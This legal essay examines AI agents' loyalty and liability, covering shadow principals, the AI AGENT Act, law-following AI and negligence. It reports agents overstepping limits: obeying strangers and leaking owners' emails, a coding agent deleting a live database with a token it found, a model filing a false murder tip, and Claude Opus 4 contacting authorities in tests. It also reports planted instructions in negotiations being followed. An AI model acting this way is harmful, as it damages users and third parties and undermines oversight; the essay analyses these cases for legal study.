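In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, legal scholar Christina Lee (2025) argues that the companies that design, build and market AI agents exert "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what the agents do, even though the agents supposedly act for their users. Lee calls these companies shadow principals and thinks their influence is a basic problem for agency law. Stocker and Lehr (2025) had already used the term for developers, platforms and advertisers in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*.

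Before the user types anything, the developer has trained the model to prefer some answers, written its standing instructions, and decided which shops it can reach and when it asks for approval. The developer can change all of this overnight with an update, while the user of the shopping agent controls only a one-sentence request about a washing machine.

Agency law's rules for hidden principals mainly cover those hidden from the other party to the deal, like the collector whose buyer bids without naming him. Lee's shadow principals are hidden from the user. Agency law also lets one agent serve two principals, as some estate agents do for a buyer and a seller, if both give informed consent. But the washing machine's buyer can hardly consent to a ranking rule she has never seen. Lee concludes that lawyers should keep agency law and adapt its existing tools to deal with developers.

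One could object that nearly every human agent is also influenced by someone other than the client. A solicitor works for a firm that sets targets and trains its staff, yet clients still regard the solicitor as theirs. Much of a developer's influence also helps the user or protects other people, for instance when it makes the agent refuse to commit fraud. Influence alone is therefore a poor test of disloyalty, and a better one is whether the developer uses it against the user's interests without telling her.

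Developers also need their users' trust. People are unlikely to connect their email and bank card to an agent that they suspect of working for advertisers, and a single news report exposing a company for this could lose it that trust. OpenAI charges for Dots, so it has a direct reason to keep subscribers happy. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and offers most of Muse free, so its incentives are more mixed, though this is not evidence that Muse steers anyone towards particular sellers.

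Trust protects users only as far as they can tell good service from bad. Liu cites a trial at Anthropic in which AI agents traded on employees' behalf. Model quality affected the prices the agents got, but the employees did not notice the difference. If people can't notice that a weaker model has cost them money, they are even less likely to notice a slightly biased ranking. Reputation should work well against crude steering, such as a flight at twice the price, but badly against a 3% tilt spread over millions of purchases. Lee's argument is most convincing for this subtler steering.

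### Agents that obey strangers

An AI agent can also end up serving someone unconnected to its user or developer. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw to set up six AI agents, each on its own cloud virtual machine. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Every agent had an owner. The agents had email accounts, long-term memory, almost unlimited control of their machines, and a chat server where they could meet people and each other. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make them misbehave.

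The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look openly harmful. They ran commands, moved files and used up their owners' computing budget on tasks that did not benefit the owners. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the text of nine of them. Another refused to reveal a social security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but then passed on the complete email that contained it. A third treated a request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and declined it, but disclosed the owner's private email address in the process.

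The agent that reset its mail system to delete one email did so at the request of someone who had asked it to keep a secret. It hadn't asked its owner, who lost a setup that had taken a long time to install. The email was still in the online mailbox.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures could happen and did not estimate their frequency. The software was at an early stage, the agents had far more freedom than Muse or Dots normally get, and the models are now several generations old. The study is still useful because the failures look like disloyalty even though nobody had bribed the agents. A dishonest property manager copies a key for a tenant who pays him, but these agents handed over their owners' emails because they were built to be helpful and could not reliably tell who was entitled to their help.

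Access control can prevent some of this. An agent that accepts instructions only through its owner's verified account would have refused most of the researchers. But verification does not protect an agent from instructions planted in text it has to read to do its job. In Liu's tests, when the other side's message in a negotiation contained a planted instruction, models followed it in 5% to 57% of cases.

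### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer (AI AGENT) Act would turn several of these duties into federal law. *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from Warner's office, says that an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like" manner. Except where they concern the bill as introduced, the details below come from the discussion draft Warner published on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026).

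The draft begins with a right to delegate on platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, a group that would include Amazon. Users could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post, and manage their settings on the same terms as the users themselves. The permission would have to be limited in scope and easy to revoke.

Platforms would have to maintain an interface that lets these agents connect on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. They could charge reasonable fees for heavy use and set security standards. A platform that turned an agent away under those standards would have to explain its decision to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, and give the company behind the agent time to fix the problem. That company could appeal to the FTC. A platform with its own AI agent would have to give competing agents an equivalent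 connection.

This would settle much of the argument between Amazon and Perplexity, but only for agents that use the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill as introduced does not address agents that control the user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user. Perplexity's Comet works that way, so the Ninth Circuit's narrow ruling on access would still matter for Comet.

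In return for access, the agents would have duties. When managing a user's affairs, they could not benefit themselves to her detriment, cause her foreseeable harm or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. They would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that she can ask to see. They could not use her data for advertising or pass her authority to another company's AI system without her specific permission.

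The loyalty rule is both looser and stricter than agency law. It is looser because it forbids only benefits that come at the user's expense, whereas a human agent may not keep a secret commission even if it does no harm. The company behind the shopping agent could keep taking commissions as long as they did not affect the choice of machine, and a record of the agent's actions may not show why it ranked one machine above another. The rule is also oddly worded, because software does not benefit from anything. The drafters could have specified that "agent" includes the company that collects the money, though the FTC would presumably read it that way.

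The draft is stricter because no contract, terms of service or consent could waive the duties. A human agent's principal can agree to a conflict of interest once she understands it. Under the draft, a user could not knowingly choose a free agent that favours its sponsors, even if she thought the occasional bad deal was worth it. That takes away a real choice, but probably not one that many people would make knowingly. Allowing waivers would let a provider put one on page 30 of its terms, and an AI agent might even accept it on the user's behalf.

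Providers would have to register with the FTC before their agents could use the interface. The draft lets the FTC accept a provider's own statement that it complies, followed by a review within 180 days. Independent bodies could also certify agents, and the FTC would then presume that a certified agent complies unless someone shows otherwise. The FTC could remove providers that break the rules from the register. It would have to count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines, so a disloyal ranking rule that affected a million people could lead to very large fines. The draft attributes an agent's breaches to its provider when they form a "pattern or practice", so a single bad purchase might have no consequences for the provider.

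The bill's duties and fines don't determine who pays for that bad purchase, and it has no other rule on losses. Suppose a registered agent buys a $2,000 washing machine because of hidden text on a web page. The FTC might remove the agent from its register, but the user would still have to rely on contract and payment law to get her money back. The agent's records would help her prove what happened. A rule on losses would be more useful to her than another duty, since most users will care more about a refund than about the provider's registration.

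Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that the June draft depends on some things that do not exist yet, including ways to keep agents' dealings private and secure. Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, according to the official record of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026). It was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

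### Where loyalty ends

A human agent has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction. A bookkeeper whose employer tells him to forge invoices can refuse, and the law expects him to tell the employer that he is refusing. He could also go to prison if he complied. An AI agent has no fear of prison, so it will refuse only if somebody builds it to.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article in the *Fordham Law Review*, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that AI agents be loyal to their principals within the limits of the law and refuse seriously illegal acts even when the principal orders them. They call an agent without this limit an AI henchman. They focus on high-stakes uses, above all in government, and on central parts of criminal and constitutional law. They think programmers no longer need to translate statutes into code one rule at a time, as earlier scholars imagined, because language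 models can read and apply laws in ordinary language. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights.

The proposal is most persuasive when applied to government. An official who wants to spy on political opponents currently needs staff to do it, and some of them may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI agents did the work and obeyed every order, that protection would disappear. Cheong and colleagues also warn that requiring undivided loyalty from an AI agent could be dangerous, because the agent might ignore its developer's safeguards to do what its user wants.

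For ordinary users the case is more mixed, partly because law is often vague and varies by place. Whether a freelancer may deduct the cost of a home office can depend on how he uses the room. A bet that is legal in New Jersey is illegal in Utah, so an agent that places bets has to know where its user is. An agent that refuses to help only with serious and clear crimes avoids most of these problems, but it will sometimes help with conduct that a court later finds unlawful, as human accountants and lawyers do.

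Refusals can also be mistaken. Suppose a man tells his AI agent to move $40,000 out of his mother's account. This could be theft, or he could be paying for her care home with her written permission. The agent can ask for proof, but a thief would lie, and an honest son might miss the payment while he looks for the document. Cheong and colleagues also cite research showing that people can get round models' safeguards fairly cheaply, so the agent would stop some honest users and let determined criminals through. A wrong refusal is usually tolerable because people can still do the task themselves. That will be less true if banks and public offices come to deal mainly with AI agents.

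The most serious objection is that developers would become enforcers of the law. A developer would decide in training how its agent interprets a statute, and a user whose agent refused would have nobody to appeal to, whereas a court hears both sides, gives reasons and allows an appeal. A government could also prevent conduct that no judge had found illegal by pressing a few companies to interpret a law broadly. These dangers grow with the number of laws the agent enforces, so the list of those laws should be short and public for consumer products. An agent could warn its user about doubtful tax deductions and parking rules, and then do what she decides.

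### Should an AI agent report its user?

Refusing an order ends the agent's part in the wrongdoing. Reporting the user goes much further, and people dislike the idea. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that, in tests where its model Claude Opus 4 had unusual freedom to act, it would sometimes contact the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quotes Ben Hyak, a co-founder of the monitoring company Raindrop AI, who wrote, "i will never give this model access to my computer".

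American agency law protects the principal less than Hyak might hope. A human agent may generally report a principal's crime to the police despite his duty to keep secrets, though he seldom has to. But the police can question him as a witness, and a court can punish him for lying.

A recent case shows what can go wrong when an AI agent acts as a witness. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that a Claude model had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was Claude Haiku 4.5, and its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled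 seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not mention forms. The police department's system marked the tip, dated 18 July, as spam, and no detective followed it up. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic's models had also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them (Stan, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, 2026). The company has switched off live internet access for its internal tests.

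The model filled in a form because filling in forms was its task. It was not reporting a user, and nothing suggests that it was trying to get anyone into trouble, so the incident is no evidence of how an AI agent would judge a user's conduct. It shows that a model can produce a plausible but baseless statement about a crime, and that such a statement can reach the police written as if by a human witness.

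Even a much more accurate system would accuse many innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom use it for a serious crime, and its agents detect 99% of the criminals and wrongly suspect one in 1,000 of the others. They would report 990 criminals and almost 10,000 innocent people, so about nine in ten reports would be false. The police would have to investigate every report or start ignoring them. Users with nothing to hide would also have good reason to keep an agent away from their email.

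An AI agent should therefore not contact the authorities on its own. If it finds strong signs of a serious crime, it can stop, tell the user why, and pass the case to people at the company that runs it, under the company's published rules. Those people could check the evidence and decide whether to report it, for instance when somebody's life is in danger. American law already works roughly like this for images of child sexual abuse, which online services must report once they know about them. The arrangement depends on staff reviewing what the agents do, and in Philadelphia's case two months passed before any staff contacted the police.

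## When are users and deployers liable for harm their AI agents cause?

Suppose the bar owner's AI agent caused $400,000 in damage when it overwrote the distributor's stock records. Contract law is of little use to the distributor because the owner had promised it nothing about those records. The distributor can try to show that the owner was careless, that she is responsible for the software as she would be for an employee, or that she owed a duty she could not delegate. Carelessness is usually the best of these claims, although it can be expensive to prove when an AI agent is involved.

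### Carelessness in choosing, instructing and supervising

California's civil code makes every person responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Other American states and England have similar rules. A claimant must generally show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and foreseeably caused the loss, according to Solicitors Journal.

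To show that the bar owner was careless, the distributor needs to find a decision she made that a careful owner would not have made. The AI agent's mistake does not prove carelessness by itself. She may have chosen an agent whose developer warned against connecting it to other companies' systems, told it to "sort out the stock" when she only wanted whiskey, or ignored an alert the week before that it had edited the wrong page.

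Nobody has settled what counts as careful use of an AI agent, but courts will probably consider the developer's instructions and official advice. Baker McKenzie mentions guidance from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which urges organisations to give AI agents no more access than they need, log what they do and keep people overseeing them. An owner who could have limited her agent to the distributor's order page but didn't gave it more access than it needed. The distributor may also be at fault, because it issued a login that let a customer edit its records. In most American states, a court would reduce the distributor's compensation by its share of the fault, so a 30% share would reduce $400,000 to $280,000.

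The owner will argue that she could not have foreseen that an order for whiskey would lead to ruined records. Courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh. While two boys were exploring, a lamp fell in and caused an explosion that burned one of them. The explosion was unforeseeable, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, so the boy won.

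Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite this case to argue that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They argue that deployers ought to know that agents can take irreversible actions nobody asked for, because so many already have. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* makes a similar argument about developers who plead that the chain of events was new or obscure.

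Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. Damage to another company's data is a foreseeable result of letting software act freely in that company's system. The false murder tip in Philadelphia is harder to fit into any category of harm that a careful deployer would have foreseen.

The distributor must also show that the owner's carelessness caused the loss. This is easier if she gave the agent too much access, because an agent confined to the order page could not have touched the records. If the distributor complains that she wasn't watching, she can reply that nobody could have stopped the agent because it finished in seconds. The distributor would do better to argue that she should not have let it make such changes without asking her.

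Missing records may be the biggest practical obstacle. The distributor can see that someone logged in as the bar and changed thousands of entries, but any record of the owner's instruction, the pages the agent read and the steps it took would be in logs kept by the owner or her provider. Repeating the request may not reproduce the error, because a language model can respond differently each time. American courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window. But this requires that such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and that the defendant controlled what caused the harm. An AI agent can make mistakes even when people use it carefully, and several companies share control of it.

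### Answering for software as for an employee

Vicarious liability would spare the distributor much of this, but it applies only if someone working for the bar committed a wrong on the job, and software cannot commit one. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. Solicitors Journal reports that the taskforce found the traditional doctrine difficult to apply directly to AI systems. An employer may still be vicariously liable for a human employee's use of AI at work. If the bar's manager had set up the agent carelessly, the bar would pay for the manager's mistake.

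Courts that wanted to go further could ask whether a human doing the same job would have been careless. A clerk who overwrote the distributor's records without checking them would have been careless, and the bar would be liable to the distributor. If software makes the same mistake, the bar may owe nothing. It is hard to see why replacing staff with software should reduce a business's liability to outsiders. The comparison with a clerk is less useful, however, when software fails in a way that no clerk would.

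Some duties, which lawyers call non-delegable, stay with a person even if she hires somebody competent to carry them out. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a California driver's brakes failed and caused a crash about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them. Only the mechanic had been careless, but the state's supreme court held the driver liable because she could not hand over her duty to maintain the brakes. The injured person has to show that the law imposes such a duty on the defendant and that someone did the work carelessly.

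In many American states, landlords have a similar duty to keep their buildings safe. If a landlord's AI agent handled repair requests and closed a tenant's report of a broken stair as a duplicate, the landlord could not avoid liability by arguing that the software was in charge of repairs. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the taskforce's final statement expanded its discussion of these non-delegable duties. But only some activities carry such duties, and the claim may fail if nobody was careless. The court in *Maloney* refused to hold drivers liable for every brake failure regardless of fault.

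### Judging conduct without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue more generally that the people who design and use AI should be held to objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant, and Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could escape these rules by using software that has no knowledge or intentions.

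Where the law requires intent, courts would presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the people behind the program would be liable for acting unreasonably. Stricter rules would apply just as they do to humans, so a firm that used software to manage clients' savings would owe them the same high standard of care as a human adviser. In general, nobody could lower their duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human one, so the bar could not do so by replacing its clerk.

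In American defamation law, a politician who sues over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model falsely says she committed a crime, she cannot prove that it had either state of mind. Ayres and Balkin would change the test to whether the model's designers took reasonable precautions, such as testing and filters.

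American law considers a speaker's state of mind partly because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes hold back some speech that is true and useful. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in requiring prosecutors in threat cases to show that the defendant had some awareness that the words were threatening. Ayres and Balkin reply that an AI program has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They don't think the public's interest in hearing what the program produces changes this, because the law does not excuse a malicious libel on the ground that people wanted to read it.

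This reply works for the program but not entirely for the person behind it. Suppose a campaigner lets an AI agent post comments about the mayor. If she writes a false one herself, the mayor has to prove that she knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Under the proposal, if the agent writes and posts it, he would only have to prove that she used the agent unreasonably, and the risk of liability might well make her say less. The proposal is therefore least convincing when an agent speaks for someone. When an agent deletes records, nobody's freedom of speech is at stake and the proposal has few drawbacks.

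*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests treating AI-generated conduct as intentional for some legal purposes, depending on a list of factors. It draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed new strategies. This approach could cover conduct that looks deliberate, but judges would have to decide how purposeful a piece of software was, and they have much more practice deciding whether its user was careful.

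### "The AI did it"

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed a plaintiff from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

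The law removes a defence without creating a new claim, so the distributor would still have to prove that the bar owner was careless. In California, she could not defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but she could argue that no reasonable person would have expected an ordering agent to edit records, and a jury might accept that. The law matters most when a defendant was careless but claims that the software's independent choice broke the causal link between the carelessness and the harm.

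Since 1 October 2026, a narrower rule in Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, applied similar reasoning to consumer protection at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson objected to talking about AI agents as if they were people, which he considers an attempt to shield companies from liability. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He wanted to rely on existing law for now and stressed that "audit trails tell the real story". According to Brinsa's *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), he added that when AI companies had claimed a system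 slipped out of control, the records later showed it had done what it was told.

Ferguson's remarks are not law, and his commission does not decide private claims for damages. His comparison also assumes that the tool worked as directed, but the hard cases are those in which it did not. He has been reluctant to blame toolmakers for what their customers do. In 2024, he dissented when the commission took action against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, and under his leadership the commission later withdrew its order. That suggests he would look first at whoever directed the AI agent. However, the commission has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' security incidents.

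### Mobley v. Workday

Companies often buy AI from a supplier that also runs it, so someone it harms may want to sue the supplier as well as the company. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley and three other applicants claim its screening tools discriminated against them and people like them on grounds including race, age and disability.

American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent under three federal statutes, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The agent in this ruling is Workday itself, a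 company that can be sued and pay, so Lin did not have to decide whether software can be a legal agent.

The applicants also don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. They rely on disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without openly singling it out. Discrimination law therefore already has the sort of standard that Ayres and Balkin want in other areas of law.

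On 22 June 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment law go ahead too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers', so Workday answers directly for its own part in their hiring. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against a ruling on the age claims (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

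The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. Lin provisionally allowed this for the age claims in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two requests Workday filed on 10 November 2026. Workday asked Lin to break up that group and not to certify others, which could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated.

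Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also points out that the plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, because people who join a lawsuit like this have mostly been rejected everywhere. The lack of evidence about scoring is a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. A rejection email doesn't show whether software ranked the applicant, so they depend on records that Workday and its customers hold.

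### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers that apply before anyone sues. Under the Act, software that screens job applicants is high-risk. A company that deploys such a system must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee it and monitor how it works. If the company finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is being used to help make decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If Workday's American customers had been required to keep such logs, the applicants might have less trouble finding out who was scored.

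These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and similar uses. The Act's bans already apply to deployers. Since February 2025, for example, employers have generally not been allowed to use AI to infer their staff's emotions.

The Act does not itself entitle an injured person to compensation. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. National courts can still treat a breach of the Act as evidence of carelessness. The high-risk list also leaves out most of what AI agents currently do. A company whose agent orders whiskey or writes code would normally have none of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, even though the agent could do a great deal of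 damage.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, it was using an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The company's founder describes what followed (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

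The agent found a login that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It used a token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database. The database was gone within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

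On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway employee Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data. The recovery greatly reduced the harm, but the rental firms had still lost a weekend to emergency work.

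When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession. A court should give it little weight and treat the log of commands as much better evidence, because a language model's account of its earlier steps is newly generated text and may not match what produced them.

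| Party | What it controlled | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user and deployer | The task, the project's rules, the files the agent could read, any backups of its own | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach and a recent backup somewhere else |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | The agent's standing instructions and which commands needed approval | Stopping for approval before any command that deletes stored data |
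| Anthropic, the model's developer | How the model was trained to handle obstacles and uncertainty | Training it more thoroughly to ask before using a password nobody gave it |
| Railway, the cloud provider | What each token allowed, how deletion worked, where backups were | Delaying deletions, and making limited tokens the obvious choice |

Railway looks most exposed to liability. Its dashboard let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but deletions requested through its API took effect at once. Railway extended the delay to the API within days, so the precaution was probably a small burden compared with the damage it could prevent. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, but they may admit it if the defendant claims that the repair was impossible. Railway's chief executive had also publicly replied to Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be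 possible". In its defence, Railway can point out that the request carried a valid token and that other customers' programs relied on the API to carry out their requests.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process did not make clear which to choose. If he is right, PocketOS is partly to blame for choosing the wrong one, though less than if the choice had been obvious. PocketOS also had no recent backup of its own.

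Anysphere's position depends partly on its advertising. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems, but the rules that failed at PocketOS were only text that the model was supposed to follow. Anthropic has the best defence. The UK taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. By April 2026 it was foreseeable that a coding agent might delete data, but Anthropic knew nothing about the token or the backups.

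Suppose a rental firm proves a loss of $10,000, and a jury puts 40% of the fault on PocketOS, 35% on Railway, 20% on Anysphere and 5% on Anthropic. In some states, the firm would have to collect each company's share separately, from $4,000 for PocketOS down to $500 for Anthropic. In California, it could recover all of a financial loss from any one of them, which could then claim contributions from the others. California's Assembly Bill 316 would stop PocketOS, Anysphere and Anthropic from arguing that the agent had acted on its own, but not Railway, which did not develop, modify or use the agent. Each of the four could still argue that the other three were at fault.

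In practice, the rental firm's claims might fail before that point. Its contract is with PocketOS and may limit what PocketOS has to pay. To recover from the other three, it would have to sue for negligence, and American courts generally reject such claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, though they disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. AI agents that work with files and money mostly cause these kinds of loss, so this rule could defeat more claims than any argument about autonomy.

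### Should a consumer be judged like a company?

PocketOS is a software company, but most people who set up Muse are not professional software developers. Assembly Bill 316 applies to both, since it covers anyone who used the AI. Negligence law also covers everyone, but the care it requires depends on the circumstances.

Suppose a man asks his AI agent to complain about a roofer who left a leak. The agent posts a review accusing the roofer of fraud, with invented details, and the roofer loses an $8,000 job. A marketing company that let an AI agent publish reviews that nobody had read would clearly be careless. Ayres and Balkin think individual users should also take reasonable steps to check AI output before they spread it, at least until errors become rare. That seems fair if the man approved the review without reading it. If the agent was supposed to ask him first and didn't, he had taken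 the precaution anyone could expect of him.

The roofer might object that the review costs him $8,000 whoever was behind it. Courts accept a similar argument about learner drivers and generally hold them to the standard of a competent driver. But drivers must pass a test and usually carry insurance, whereas anyone can set up a shopping agent in a few minutes. A company can test an AI agent on dummy data, read its logs and negotiate with its supplier, while a consumer usually gets only a few settings and a warning that the agent makes mistakes.

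Courts should therefore judge consumers on the choices their product gives them, such as which accounts they connect and whether they switch off approvals. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home and gives it control of the whole computer takes on much of a deployer's role and should have to take more care than someone who leaves Muse on its default settings.

There is less reason to make consumers pay for mistakes they could not have prevented. Employers are liable for their staff's mistakes partly because they profit from the work and can spread the cost across their customers, and consumers can do neither. If the man was not careless, the roofer will have to claim against the company behind the AI agent, which may argue that it was careful too.

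## What do developers owe when they release AI agents?

The roofer who lost an $8,000 job because of a review an AI agent invented can sue the company behind the agent, but the company may reply that it took every reasonable precaution. To judge that defense, a court needs to know what a developer should do before it releases an agent and while people use it. American and European lawmakers have spelled out only some of these duties, mostly with catastrophes in mind. Judges have to work out the rest from negligence and product liability law, and legislators disagree about whether a developer that did everything right should still pay damages.

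### Before release

A developer should find out before its customers do how its AI agent behaves when a login fails or a web page contains planted instructions. The main American statute on testing is California's SB 53, passed in 2025, which makes the largest developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. The risks it covers are roughly those of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without ever testing whether its agent deletes customers' databases. The EU's AI Act also requires testing of the most powerful general-purpose models, but again for large-scale risks.

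For smaller harms, the duty to test comes from negligence law. A developer that skipped a test its competitors routinely run would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. LawAI, a think tank, wants Congress to create an explicit duty to test models for unexpected capabilities, including agentic behaviour.

Safe default permissions have less legal support. No general American statute requires an AI agent to start with read-only access or ask before it deletes anything. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software to be secure by default, but its main duties start only in December 2027. For now, safe defaults depend on companies' own choices, such as Meta's decision to make Muse stop before it sends an email, and on the risk that a court will treat a dangerous default as a design defect.

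The duty to warn has a clearer legal basis, because American courts have long held makers liable for failing to warn of dangers they knew or should have known about. Meta's warning that Muse will make mistakes is honest but too general to act on. A more specific warning, such as that an agent may permanently delete files, lets users make a backup first. But even a specific warning does not usually excuse a design that the developer could easily have made safer.

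### While people are using it

Without a record of what an AI agent did, nobody can repair it properly or prove a claim. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not class most AI agents as high-risk. In the United States, three federal agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The practices call for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a reconstruction of what the agent did, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A company that only sells a shopping agent has no comparable guidance, although American courts can penalise it for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit.

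Users also need a way to stop an AI agent even if the model misreads their instructions. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, so a written order to stop would have been a poor safeguard. Cancelling the agent's passwords or cutting its network connection is more dependable. But stopping an agent halfway through a task can do damage. If it has cancelled a traveller's old flight but not yet booked the new one, she needs to see what it left unfinished.

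The AI Act will require a stop button or something similar for high-risk systems. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In the United States, a developer's duty to provide a way to stop an ordinary AI agent therefore depends mostly on product liability law.

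Several developers have promised to monitor their models after release. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

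President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The roofer could not sue a company just for breaking it, but he might use it as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable. Many American states also require makers who discover serious dangers after a sale to warn customers, which gives monitoring some legal support.

### Reporting and repair

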